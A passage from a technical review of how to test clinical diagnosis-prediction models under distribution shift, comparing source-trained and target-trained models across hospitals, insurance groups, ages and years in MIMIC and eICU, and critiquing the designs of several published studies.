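Suppose a model detects a diagnosis with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two hospitals. The hospitals differ only in the prevalence of the diagnosis. Among patients with the diagnosis, records have the same distribution in both hospitals, and the same is true among patients without it.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
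| Patients with the diagnosis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the diagnosis | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Staff at the second hospital get six false alarms for every correct one, even though the model is exactly as good as before at telling patients with the diagnosis from those without it. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more cases.

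Prevalence can differ greatly between hospitals. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) combined intensive-care data from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the US. Acute kidney injury occurred in 18.6% of eligible stays in the Amsterdam database and 41.7% in MIMIC-IV, which is from Boston. If a model made one prediction per stay, with the sensitivity and specificity above, 65% of its alarms would be correct in Amsterdam and 85% in Boston. Rockenschaub and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it can still be interpreted when prevalence differs this way.

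| Score | If only prevalence changes |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC | no change |
| Precision, F1, AUPRC | fall as the diagnosis becomes rarer |
| ECE | gets worse in either direction, if the model was well calibrated before |
| Recall@k, accuracy@k, NDCG@k | move with the mix of diagnoses |
| Weighted F1 | moves with each code's prevalence and with the mix |

The list scores change with the mix of diagnoses because some diagnoses are easier to predict than others. Suppose a model lists high blood pressure in 80% of the visits where staff code it, and sepsis in 20% of the visits where staff code sepsis. If three quarters of the coded diagnoses are high blood pressure and the rest are sepsis, the model finds 65% of them. If the two are equally common, it finds 50%, although it is no worse at predicting either.

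Hu and colleagues predicted death after discharge as well as next-visit diagnoses. For death, models trained and tested on the same kind of patients had similar AUROCs on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, 0.71 and 0.69, but their AUPRCs were 0.17 and 0.08. AUPRC usually falls when the outcome is rarer, even if AUROC doesn't, and the most likely explanation is that a smaller share of the MIMIC-IV patients died, since that database covers ordinary wards as well as intensive care.

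AUROC can still change with case mix. In the earlier heart-failure example, 60% of patients with a history of the disease get the code again, against 5% of everyone else. A model that predicts exactly 60% and 5% has an AUROC of 0.83 in a hospital where a fifth of patients have that history, but 0.68 in a heart clinic where four fifths do. Its probabilities are still correct at the clinic, but most patients there have the same 60% risk, so no model can rank them by risk.

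### Three scores for one test

A test for shift needs three scores because patients can be harder to predict in one place than another. The home score is the source model's performance on held-out source patients, and the transfer score is the same model's performance on target patients. The target-trained score is the performance of a new model trained on target patients and tested on other target patients. Papers often call this new model the oracle.

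Rockenschaub and colleagues give an example from sepsis in intensive care, with eICU as the source and MIMIC-IV as the target.

| Score | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | eICU | eICU | 0.749 |
| Transfer | eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.769 |
| Target-trained | MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV | 0.824 |

The home and transfer scores alone suggest that the model travels well, and even improves slightly. But a model trained on MIMIC-IV does much better on the same patients. The arithmetic is simple:

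home − transfer = (home − target-trained) + (target-trained − transfer)

−0.020 = −0.075 + 0.055

The difference between the home and transfer scores is the change a user would notice after moving the model, and it combines two effects. The first is the difference between the home and target-trained scores, which measures how much harder or easier the target patients are for a model trained on the same population. Here it is −0.075, meaning they are easier. The second is the difference between the target-trained and transfer scores, here 0.055, which is the performance lost by using a model trained elsewhere. Both of these models are tested on the same patients, with the same prevalence and number of codes, so neither has an easier test.

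The eICU model's deficit probably isn't due to a shortage of data, since eICU had 123,864 eligible stays for the sepsis task and MIMIC-IV had 67,056. Part of it may come from the definition of sepsis. Rockenschaub and colleagues usually required both antibiotics and a microbiological culture to count an infection as suspected, but eICU has so few culture records that they used antibiotics alone. A model trained on MIMIC-IV learns the same definition that is used to test it on MIMIC-IV. The 0.055 therefore measures the combined effect of all the differences between the databases, including their labels, and separating the causes requires further tests.

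Calibration is easier to judge because the ideal ECE is 0 in every population, so a tester can detect miscalibration using only data from the target patients. It still needs to be checked separately from how well the model ranks patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that models trained on several databases often overestimated risk in a database not used for training, and they warn that a model may need recalibration even when it still ranks patients well.

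### Equal training and error bars

A target-trained model needs enough data to show what performance is achievable. Too little data is a common problem because hospitals that want to borrow a model often have few patients of their own. In one case in *Domain Generalizer (2020)*, a study of medical image segmentation, a model trained on other domains beat the target-trained one, which had fewer training subjects. When the target-trained model had a larger training set, it did better than most of the alternatives.

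Comparing models trained on equal numbers of patients separates the effect of a shift from the effect of training size. Suppose a model trained on 3,000 of a new hospital's own patients reaches a recall@10 of 34% there, and one trained on a random 3,000 source patients reaches 29%. The shift lowers recall by five points. A model trained on all 30,000 source patients reaches 35% at the new hospital, so comparing only that model with the hospital's own would hide the loss. The hospital should still use the large source model, because the extra data more than make up for the shift. A good test reports both comparisons, since the first measures the effect of the shift and the second shows which model performs better at the hospital.

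The two models also need the same architecture and amount of tuning. The tester should choose the source model's settings using source patients, and should not use the final test patients to make any choices. The tester must score both models on the same list of target diagnoses, including any that the source model has no output for.

Random variation can be as large as the effect of the shift. Suppose recall@10 has a standard deviation of 20 points across patients. With 1,000 test patients, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±1.2 points. Home and transfer scores come from different patients, so with 1,000 in each group the interval for their difference is about ±1.8 points. Source-trained and target-trained models can be tested on the same target patients, and a patient whose diagnoses are hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the other. If the two models' scores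 have a correlation of 0.8, the interval for their difference shrinks to about ±0.8 points.

Testers usually compute such an interval with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random with replacement, recompute both scores and their difference, and repeat this about a thousand times. Each draw should include all of a patient's visits, because visits by the same person are not independent. Testers should also train each model several times from different random starting points. Many papers report only the spread between training runs, which is often tiny and doesn't show how much the result would change with different patients.

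### A fall and a rise across insurance types

In their work on Causal Healthcare Embedding, a method for training models to withstand shifts, Luo and colleagues tested five standard networks on predicting next-visit diagnoses. For one test, they split patients at random, with 75% for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing. For the other, they trained the networks only on patients with Medicare, the US federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, and tested them on privately insured patients in MIMIC-III and on patients with "Other" insurance in MIMIC-IV. The table gives NDCG@10 for the networks without the new method.

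| Network | MIMIC-III, random | MIMIC-III, by insurance | Change | MIMIC-IV, random | MIMIC-IV, by insurance | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM (a basic recurrent network) | 0.265 | 0.208 | −21% | 0.347 | 0.440 | +27% |
| RETAIN | 0.341 | 0.239 | −30% | 0.410 | 0.520 | +27% |
| Dipole | 0.307 | 0.229 | −26% | 0.380 | 0.474 | +25% |
| ConCare (a self-attention network) | 0.296 | 0.214 | −28% | 0.375 | 0.491 | +31% |
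| StageNet | 0.336 | 0.215 | −36% | 0.398 | 0.572 | +44% |

The changes in performance are too consistent to be chance, but they don't measure the effect of the insurance shift in either database. Taken alone, the MIMIC-III results would suggest that a change of insurance lowers a model's performance by about a quarter. The same calculation on MIMIC-IV would imply that training on Medicare patients alone makes a model much better for everyone else, which is hard to believe.

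One reason is that the random test set includes Medicare patients and the insurance test set doesn't. The insurance group is therefore younger, with different diseases and probably different numbers of codes, and its diagnoses may simply be easier or harder to predict. In MIMIC-IV, for example, many people under 65 with three or more admissions might be returning for rounds of the same treatment, such as chemotherapy, and receiving nearly the same codes each time. This is a guess, but scoring old and new diagnoses separately would test it. The "Other" group in MIMIC-IV also differs from the "Private" group in MIMIC-III, so the shift isn't the same in the two databases.

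The training sets also differ, because the random split trains on 75% of all patients and the insurance split trains on 70% of the Medicare patients. If Medicare covered half of the 1,970 patients in the MIMIC-III cohort, the training set would shrink from about 1,480 patients to about 690. That reduction could lower the score even if insurance made no difference.

A home score would come from testing the Medicare-trained model on other Medicare patients. Luo and colleagues could have used part of the 30% of Medicare patients they had set aside for validation. The random split doesn't supply a home score either, because its models are trained and tested on patients with all insurance types.

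The most important missing comparison is with a model trained on the target population. If a RETAIN model trained on privately insured MIMIC-III patients scored 0.24 on other privately insured patients, the shift would have caused none of the fall in performance, and these patients would just be hard to predict. If it scored 0.34, the shift would account for nearly the whole fall. On MIMIC-IV, a model trained on "Other" patients might reach 0.60. The Medicare-trained model would then be losing 0.08 on these patients because of the shift, even though it appears to have gained 0.11.

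One of the study's results suggests that the rise on MIMIC-IV hides a loss. Causal Healthcare Embedding raised StageNet's score on the insurance test from 0.572 to 0.686, while the model still trained only on Medicare patients. With ordinary training, the model therefore scored at least 0.11 below what was achievable on these patients. The method added less than 0.01 on the random split, so a general weakness in StageNet's training is a less likely explanation.

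### Source-trained against target-trained models

Hu and colleagues supply the comparison that the insurance study lacks. To test UdonCare, their own method for handling shifts, they also trained an ordinary transformer on source patients and another on target patients. They did this for three shifts:

- In MIMIC-III, the source is patients with Medicare or Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), and the target is privately insured patients.
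- In MIMIC-IV, the target is patients admitted after 2017, and the source is those admitted from 2013 until then.
- In eICU, the target is hospitals in the Midwest, and the source is hospitals in the rest of the US.

The relative gap below is the difference between the two models' scores divided by the target-trained model's score. All scores are percentages for predicting diagnoses at the next visit.

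| Shift | Weighted F1, source-trained | Weighted F1, target-trained | Relative gap | Recall@10, source-trained | Recall@10, target-trained | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance (MIMIC-III) | 21.3 | 27.0 | 21% | 31.1 | 39.5 | 21% |
| Time (MIMIC-IV) | 20.1 | 28.1 | 29% | 31.5 | 40.5 | 22% |
| Hospitals (eICU) | 53.9 | 63.2 | 15% | 71.4 | 79.1 | 10% |

The ranking of the shifts depends on how the gap is calculated, so time doesn't necessarily do the most damage, or a change of hospital the least. In points of weighted F1, the hospital gap is the largest at 9.3, followed by time at 8.0 and insurance at 5.7. The hospital shift also increases missed diagnoses the most. In eICU, the source-trained model misses 37% more diagnoses than the target-trained one, compared with 15% more for the time shift and 14% more for insurance.

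The tasks behind the three rows differ. In MIMIC, the models choose from more than 4,500 codes, and a MIMIC-III visit has 13 on average. A later study by an overlapping team, *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), describes the eICU data in more detail. Because eICU has no dates for hospital visits, the study treats each hospital stay as a separate patient and each intensive care admission within it as a visit. The "next visit" is a return to intensive care during the same hospital stay, when the patient still has many of the same problems. An average visit has only 4.4 codes, so a list of ten can easily cover them all. The UdonCare study prepared its eICU data with a public toolkit and probably has the same kind of visit, which would explain why its eICU scores are twice as high as its MIMIC scores.

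The later study tested a method called ExtraCare, and its eICU results show how much such scores depend on the set-up. It trained on hospitals in the Northeast and South (the source) and tested on those in the West and Midwest (the target). Its only input was diagnosis codes, whereas the UdonCare study also used treatment codes. Weighted F1 was 61.1 for the source-trained model and 69.7 for the target-trained one. Both figures are about seven points higher than in the UdonCare study, but the relative gap is similar, at 12%. The ExtraCare study also chose its saved model by the highest F1 on the test set, which makes scores higher than they would be on new patients.

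A 12–15% drop in performance between regions is somewhat surprising. According to Rockenschaub and colleagues, two earlier studies of intensive-care prediction in eICU had trouble finding regions or hospitals where models failed to generalise. The models in those studies did not have to match full lists of diagnosis codes, which may differ between hospitals even when their patients are similar.

The main doubt about the time shift is the 2015 switch to ICD-10, which falls within the source period. The UdonCare study calls all its labels ICD-9 and doesn't explain how it treated ICD-10 codes. If it kept both kinds, the source-trained model learned many diseases under codes that were no longer used by the time of the test, and had only about two years of data on the new ones. If it converted the new codes back to ICD-9, the conversion would have changed some labels. The target-trained model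 was trained and tested on patients coded in the same way. Coding therefore probably accounts for some of the 29% gap, and could account for most of it.

ExtraCare tests a shift over time on data with no obvious switch of coding system. The data come from OCHIN, a network of US clinics that share one record system, with diagnoses in ICD-10. On patients from 2022–2023, a model trained on patients up to 2021 had a weighted F1 of 63.8, 16% below the 76.1 of a target-trained model. But the later group is larger (120,917 patients against 78,786), so the target-trained model probably had more training data. The five most frequent codes in the earlier years also include F41.9 (an unspecified anxiety disorder) twice, with and without the dot, while the later years' top five has only the version with the dot. If the two versions stayed separate in training, the source-trained model learned one disorder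 as two labels. The earlier top five also includes A311, recorded for 14% of patients. In ICD-10 that code would be a rare mycobacterial skin infection, so here it almost certainly means something else. Anyone who repeats the test should fix such codes first.

Sample sizes are a further reason not to rank the three rows of the UdonCare table. The study doesn't report how many patients were source and how many were target. It splits target patients into 20% for validation and 80% for testing, with no separate training set, and says that every model except the target-trained one had not seen the test set. The gaps are too large if that model trained on its own test patients, and too small if it trained only on the 20%, because it then had little data. An F1 of 27–28% would be low for a network tested on its own training patients, so the training and test sets probably contained at least partly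 different patients. Weighted F1 varies by at most 0.2 points over five training runs, but this doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of test patients.

The insurance result has the fewest problems of the three, because MIMIC-III has only ICD-9 codes and both groups come from the same hospital and years. Its 21% gap also makes it more plausible that the shift caused some of the fall in Luo and colleagues' MIMIC-III test. It can't show how much, because Luo and colleagues trained only on Medicare patients and required three visits instead of two, and the UdonCare study has no home score to show whether privately insured patients are harder to predict.

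Another weakness of relative gaps is that they are calculated as if zero were the worst possible score, but random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Hu and colleagues also predicted readmission in eICU, where the source-trained model had an AUROC of 0.513 and the target-trained model had 0.693. The gap is 26% of the target-trained model's AUROC, but 93% of its margin above chance. For death after discharge, the gap is 76% of that margin across insurance types in MIMIC-III and 52% across time in MIMIC-IV.

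For next-visit diagnoses, the natural baseline is copying the last visit's codes. Suppose this baseline had a weighted F1 of 15 on the privately insured patients in MIMIC-III. The source-trained model would then score 6.3 points above it and the target-trained model 12.0, so the shift would remove nearly half of the gain over copying that training on local patients provides. If copying scored 45 in eICU, where visits are only days apart, the shift there would also remove about half of the gain, and the apparent difference between the two shifts would almost disappear.

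## Testing on a different group of patients in the same hospital

The insurance splits are one example of a more general test, in which researchers train a model on some of a hospital's patients and test it on a group missing from the training data. Both groups share the same coders, laboratories and record system, so a drop in performance is easier to attribute to differences between the patients than when the years or the hospital also change. Most of the direct evidence comes from models that predict death or length of stay, and recent studies of diagnosis prediction mostly address a slightly different question.

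### Choosing the group

| Group left out | What the test imitates | What else tends to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | An ageing district, or a move to a geriatric ward | Length of history, chronic diseases, death rate |
| Sex | A veterans' hospital that admits more women | Whole diagnoses, such as complications of pregnancy |
| Ethnicity | A new clinic in another part of the city | Insurance, and how completely staff record ethnicity |
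| Ward or type of admission | An emergency department's model used for planned surgery | Severity, and what staff know on arrival |
| Main illness | A general hospital's model used in a heart centre | Nearly everything the model has to predict |

Splitting patients by one characteristic can also change the mix of another. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) divides MIMIC-IV into 21,669 emergency, 3,464 elective and 746 urgent admissions. Staff recorded the patient's ethnicity as "Other" in 43% of the urgent admissions and 14% of the rest, so a test on urgent patients also changes the ethnic mix, or at least how staff record it.

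When a test of next-visit diagnosis prediction splits patients by main illness, it should use the main diagnosis from the last completed visit. Splitting by the next visit's main diagnosis would select the test set using the answer the model has to predict. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* sorts intensive-care stays by their primary discharge diagnosis, which is reasonable because the task there is to predict vital signs, not diagnoses.

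Leaving a whole group out of training creates a more severe shift than most real changes, in which the mix of patients shifts gradually. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) simulates a gradual change. It trains a model on patients aged 18–52 to predict death within 14 days, then mixes a growing share of patients over 85 into the test set.

Let v be a patient's age, which affects both the disease y and the measurements x. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński et al., 2024) proves that P(y | x, v) stays the same if only the age mix P(v) changes. This follows from Bayes' rule, because P(y | x, v) can be computed from P(x | y, v) and P(y | v), and neither depends on how many patients there are of each age. A model that takes age as an input can therefore handle an older population, while a model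 without it generally can't. But if the training data contain nobody over 80, the model has to extrapolate to those ages, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Keeping group size out of the comparison

Patient groups in one hospital are rarely the same size, and a model trained on the larger group has an advantage. In *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) used logistic regression to predict death in MIMIC-III. A model trained on men did slightly better on women than one trained on women, and a model trained on both did best. The data held 11,629 cases for men and 9,510 for women, so the men's model may have done better than the women's only because it had more training data.

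Randomly cutting every training set to the size of the smallest removes that advantage, and repeating the cut shows how much the result depends on which patients remain. Groups with the same number of patients can still have very different numbers of outcomes. If 7% of one group and 20% of another die, a sample of 5,000 patients from each will include about 350 deaths in the first and 1,000 in the second. In diagnosis prediction, the tester should report the number of positive cases of each important diagnosis and the number of visits per patient.

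Small test groups also make results less precise, and no adjustment to the training data can fix this. In *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) predicted blood pressure in MIMIC-III. They trained on 3,560 patients of European descent and tested on 383 of African, 143 of Latino and 119 of Asian descent. If recall@10 had a standard deviation of 20 points across patients, as in the earlier example, its average over 119 patients would have a 95% interval of about ±3.6 points.

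### BEDS-Bench: age and sex

Avati and colleagues combined MIMIC-III with records from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. They kept each patient's first admission if it lasted at least 30 hours, and gave the models the first 24 hours of data. The models predicted death in hospital, a further stay of more than three days, and a further stay of more than seven days. They cut the training sets within each comparison to the same size.

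They tested seven algorithms: logistic regression, a Gaussian process, two kinds of decision-tree forest (random and Mondrian), an ordinary neural network, a recurrent network, and SNGP, a neural network designed to give less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. For the age test, they report results for models trained on patients aged 15–50. The table gives AUROC for predicting death.

| Tested on ages | Death rate | Logistic regression | Random forest | Recurrent network |
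| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15–50 | 7.2% | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| 50–60 | 9.7% | 0.757 | 0.790 | 0.793 |
| 60–70 | 11.9% | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.744 |
| 70–80 | 14.6% | 0.661 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| Over 80 | 19.9% | 0.611 | 0.623 | 0.667 |

All seven algorithms scored 0.11 to 0.19 lower on the over-80s than on the youngest group. The size of the drop depends on the outcome as well as the algorithm. In predicting stays of more than three further days, logistic regression fell from 0.722 to 0.558, but the random forest fell only from 0.757 to 0.713.

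Training on one sex and testing on the other made almost no difference. When tested on women, logistic regression had an AUROC for death of 0.779 when trained on women and 0.781 when trained on men. On men, the figures were 0.762 and 0.765. None of the seven algorithms lost more than 0.02 by training on the other sex. The benchmark used equal numbers of women and men for training, so this is good evidence that sex matters little for predicting death. The evidence is weaker for predicting a full list of diagnoses, because some occur in only one sex.

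### The Chinese children and the newborns

Models trained on MIMIC-III adults predicted death poorly in the Chinese children. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.307 for the neural network to 0.685 for the Gaussian process, and three of the seven were below chance. Models trained on the children scored 0.75 to 0.83. An AUROC of 0.307 means the model gave a surviving child a higher risk than a dying one about 69% of the time. The test set held roughly 150 deaths, too many for chance to explain such a low score. Age, country, hospital and coding system all changed at once, so the result gives little information about the effect of age alone.

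Some models seemed to do better on MIMIC-III's newborns than on its adults. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.706 on adults and 0.935 on newborns. The newborn scores are uncertain because only 0.5% of the 7,651 newborns died, which leaves about eight deaths in the 20% of patients used for testing. Moving one of those eight babies from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom would lower AUROC by about 0.12. AUROC on newborns also varied widely between algorithms, from 0.122 for the Mondrian forest to 0.946 for the Gaussian process.

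Newborns may also be easier to rank by risk of death. Most are fairly healthy, and the few who die are probably receiving much more treatment, which is a warning sign in adults as well. A logistic regression trained on newborns scored only 0.790 on them, but its training set included only about 30 deaths, compared with about 800 in an adult training set of the same size. The adult model predicted newborn deaths well but not length of stay, where outcomes are plentiful. Its AUROC on newborns was 0.511 for predicting stays of more than three further days.

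### Calibration and confidence

The published calibration error of logistic regression for predicting death doubled, from 0.122 at ages 15–50 to 0.255 over 80. This may not be a serious failure, because the figures are suspiciously large even for patients like those the model was trained on. They look like the average distance between each patient's predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. A model that gives everyone the group's true death rate p has zero calibration error, but its average distance is 2p(1 − p).

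| Trained and tested on | Outcome | Rate | 2p(1 − p) | Published calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newborns | Death | 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Chinese children | Death | 6.0% | 0.113 | 0.102 |
| Ages 15–50 | Death | 7.2% | 0.134 | 0.122 |
| Adults | Death | 13.3% | 0.231 | 0.201 |
| Adults | Over 7 more days | 42.9% | 0.490 | 0.474 |

The match is too close to be a coincidence. The paper's formula for calibration error is the standard one, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the code. On the over-80s, a model that gave everyone a 7.2% risk of death would score 0.242 by this measure, while one that gave everyone the correct 19.9% would score 0.319, so the better-calibrated model would look worse. The doubling is therefore not evidence that models trained on younger patients underestimate risk in older ones, though they may well do so.

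Avati and colleagues also tested whether models are less confident about unfamiliar patients. They defined confidence as how close a predicted probability is to 0 or 1, and measured how often a random unfamiliar patient gets a less confident prediction than a random familiar one. A score of 0.5 means no difference. For predictions of death, the score between the sexes stayed at 0.49–0.51. They reasonably don't count this as a failure, because the models worked equally well on both sexes.

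With the over-80s, logistic regression scored 0.713 for death but 0.255 for stays of more than three further days. The second score means it was usually more confident about the over-80s, although it ranked their risk of a long stay much less accurately. A likely reason for the difference between the scores is that it predicted higher probabilities for older patients in both tasks. Most predicted risks of death are well below 50%, so a higher risk is closer to 50% and counts as less confident, whereas long stays are common, so a higher probability is closer to 100% and counts as more confident. The test therefore partly measures how common the outcome is. More extreme scores are no more informative, since the neural network scored 0.000 and SNGP 1.000 when trained on newborns and tested on adults, yet both ranked adults' risk of death worse than chance.

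### Are old patients harder to predict?

The benchmark includes no score for a model trained on patients over 80. The 0.156 drop in logistic regression's AUROC on these patients could therefore come from training on other patients, or from their deaths being harder for any model to predict.

*Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (2022) predicted death in intensive care in MIMIC-IV, training models on one age group and testing them on the others. The table gives AUROC without domain adaptation.

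| Trained on | Tested on 20–45 | Tested on 46–65 | Tested on 66–85 | Tested on over 85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–45 | – | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.617 |
| 46–65 | 0.818 | – | 0.790 | 0.696 |
| 66–85 | 0.787 | 0.833 | – | 0.751 |
| Over 85 | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.736 | – |

In the last column, AUROC rises by 0.134 as the training patients get older, although the test patients stay the same. Much of the weakness of the model trained on the youngest patients therefore comes from its training data. But the best score in that column is lower than the best in any other, so outcomes may also be harder to predict for the oldest patients. The study did not equalise group sizes, and the 20–45 group probably had the fewest deaths, which would weaken any model trained on it. Training and testing a model on over-85s would help to separate these effects.

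### Recognising diseases in MIMIC-III

In *Understanding Behavior of Clinical Models under Domain Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Rajan and Sattigeri (2018) tested phenotyping, a task closer to diagnosis prediction. Their convolutional network used bedside and laboratory measurements to classify whether a patient had any disease from a chosen set. Phenotyping identifies diseases of the current stay, not the next one.

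To choose the sets, they looked for diseases that tend to occur together in the source patients. They then repeated the search in the target patients and added any diseases strongly linked to the original ones. For example, when the source patients were men and the target patients were women, the source set was irregular heartbeat and heart failure, and the target set also included coronary artery disease.

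Across the age, sex and ethnicity tests, AUPRC ranged from about 0.65 to 0.9. The three hardest tests used models trained on White patients for minorities, models trained on men for women, and models trained on patients aged 60 and over for younger ones. About 60% of patients in each dataset had a disease from the set, so random guessing would score 0.5 to 0.6, depending on how the study weighted the two classes. A score of 0.65 is therefore poor. The study includes no scores on held-out source patients and no models trained on the target group, so we can't tell how much the shift lowered performance.

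The expanded disease sets also make the sex result hard to compare with the benchmark's. A model trained on men to find two heart conditions gets a lower score for missing a third in women, even if it works equally well in both sexes on the original two. For White patients and minorities, the target set added chronic kidney disease, secondary high blood pressure and diabetes. These tests measure the combined effect of changing the patients and the definition of the outcome. Both can change together in practice, but the results don't show the effect of sex or ethnicity alone.

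The study also changed the diseases without changing the patient group. Adding new diseases to the target did surprisingly little harm. Models did worse when they were trained on patients with one of two kinds of disease and tested on patients with both. This suggests testing a next-visit model on patients with unusual combinations of diagnoses as well as patients with new diagnoses. Flipping 10% of the training labels did little damage, but flipping 20% did more. Changing how often measurements were taken also hurt performance, while missing measurements mattered less.

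### What newer studies of diagnoses found

Recent studies usually train a model on all patients and then test it on each group separately. This shows which groups get worse predictions, but not what happens when a group is missing from the training data. The table gives the AUROC from four of these studies.

| Predicted diagnosis | Younger | Older | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer, from coded diagnoses and drugs | 0.86 (50–64) | 0.82 (65 and over) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
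| Structural heart disease, from heart tracings in MIMIC-IV | 0.773 (under 65) | 0.732 (80 and over) | 0.778 | 0.801 |
| Type 2 diabetes, from survey answers | 0.742 (18–39) | 0.607 (60 and over) | 0.723 | 0.712 |
| Cardiovascular disease within ten years, from UK records | – | – | 0.736 | 0.775 |

The figures come from *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) and *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention*.

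All three studies that report results by age group found worse ranking among older patients, as the benchmark did. Their models were not trained only on young patients, which supports the idea that older patients are harder to rank even when the training data includes them. One reason may be that age is a strong predictor, but it helps less when everyone in the group is old.

Differences between ethnic groups were mostly small. The pancreatic cancer model scored 0.82 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* reported 0.722 for Black, 0.726 for White and 0.713 for Hispanic patients. The gap between Hispanic and White patients could be chance, but it remained when the study reduced the number of White patients, and a similar gap in a second dataset was statistically significant. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable,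 Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), which used MIMIC-IV, AUROC differed by only 0.011 between ethnic groups. This small difference is less reassuring because the overall AUROC was only 0.689, so the model did not predict very well for any group.

A patient's illness can affect model performance more than any of these factors. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* predicted death within 14 days at seven Toronto hospitals. AUROC was 0.87 for patients with infections, 0.77 for those with cancer and 0.75 for a group consisting mainly of palliative-care patients. But the palliative group had the highest AUPRC, at 0.63, compared with 0.45 for patients with infections, probably because far more of the palliative patients died.

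The insurance split by Hu and colleagues remains the closest comparable test for models that predict the complete list of diagnoses at a patient's next visit. Splitting patients by age and training a model on each group would be a useful addition and would require only MIMIC data.

### How a stable average hides a failing group

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 900 patients under 80 and 100 over 80, and recall@10 is 35% in both groups. A new version finds 36% of diagnoses in the younger patients and 26% in the older ones. Overall recall is still 35%, so a tester who looks only at the average would think the new version is just as good, although it misses many more diagnoses in the over-80s.

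AUROC can also mislead because a model can score above 0.50 just by telling apart groups with different death rates. In the benchmark, the death rate was 7.2% among the youngest patients and 19.9% among the oldest. On a test set with equal numbers of each, a model that used only the patient's age group would have an AUROC of 0.64, but 0.50 within each group. A mixed test set can therefore make a model look useful even when it can't tell which patients of the same age are more likely to die.

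A model can treat groups differently even when its AUROC is the same for all of them. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models within one hospital. None had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but their false-alarm rates at a shared threshold differed. A tester should therefore report sensitivity and the false-alarm rate for each group at the threshold that staff will use.

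A model may fail on a group of patients that no column in the database identifies. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) uses the term "hidden stratification" for large differences in performance between unlabelled subgroups. In diagnosis prediction, such a subgroup might be patients with heart failure whose kidney disease is missing from their records.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such groups automatically. In many benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, and researchers often take this as a sign that misleading shortcuts are rare. The search found coherent subsets of the shifted data where this pattern does not hold. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers,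 Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. A search through enough subsets will find some failures by chance, so a tester using this method should check any failing subgroup on patients whose data were not used to find it.

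## Testing on later years

Hospitals train diagnosis models on past patients and use them on future ones, so every model in use faces some shift over time. Most published tests on later years evaluate models that predict death, length of stay or a single disease. The closest evidence for models that predict the full list of next-visit diagnoses is still Hu and colleagues' test on MIMIC-IV patients admitted after 2017.

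### Train, freeze, score and compare

The tester chooses a cut-off date, trains the model on data from before it, and freezes the model along with its code list, its alarm thresholds and any adjustment of its probabilities. The tester scores the frozen model separately on each later period, then trains a new model on patients from the latest period and compares the two models on other patients from that period. Like the earlier three-score comparison, this separates the effect of the old model's age from any change in how hard the patients' diagnoses are to predict.

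Scoring each period separately shows whether a model's performance declines slowly or suddenly. A single average over ten years is much the same in both cases. An ageing population, new treatments and changes in which tests staff order usually lower performance a little each year. New record software, new diagnosis codes or a pandemic can lower it within weeks.

The cut-off should apply to the date of the predicted visit. Suppose the cut-off is the end of 2013, and a patient leaves hospital in November 2013 and returns in 2015. The diagnosis codes from 2015 don't exist yet at the cut-off, so this pair of visits can't be in the training data. Patients discharged in late 2013 therefore enter the training data only if they came back within weeks, and patients who return that soon are usually sicker. One fix is to predict only returns within a year and leave out discharges from the year before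 the cut-off.

Patients with admissions both before and after the cut-off also complicate testing. In real use, some patients are also in the model's training data, and their chronic diseases make their later diagnoses easy to predict. If the tester removes them, the test set contains only patients first admitted after the cut-off, whose histories are short. It is best to report separate scores for returning and new patients. Studies of intensive care often avoid the problem by using one stay per patient.

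Another design fixes the test year and varies the training year. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) used data from Hong Kong's public hospitals to train a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested them all on 2018. AUROC for death was 0.852 for the 2008 model, 0.881 for the 2013 model and 0.878 for the 2017 model, so the 2008 model scored less than 0.03 below either later model. Because the test patients were the same for every model, their difficulty can't explain the differences, although the size of each year's training set might.

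### What a random split hides

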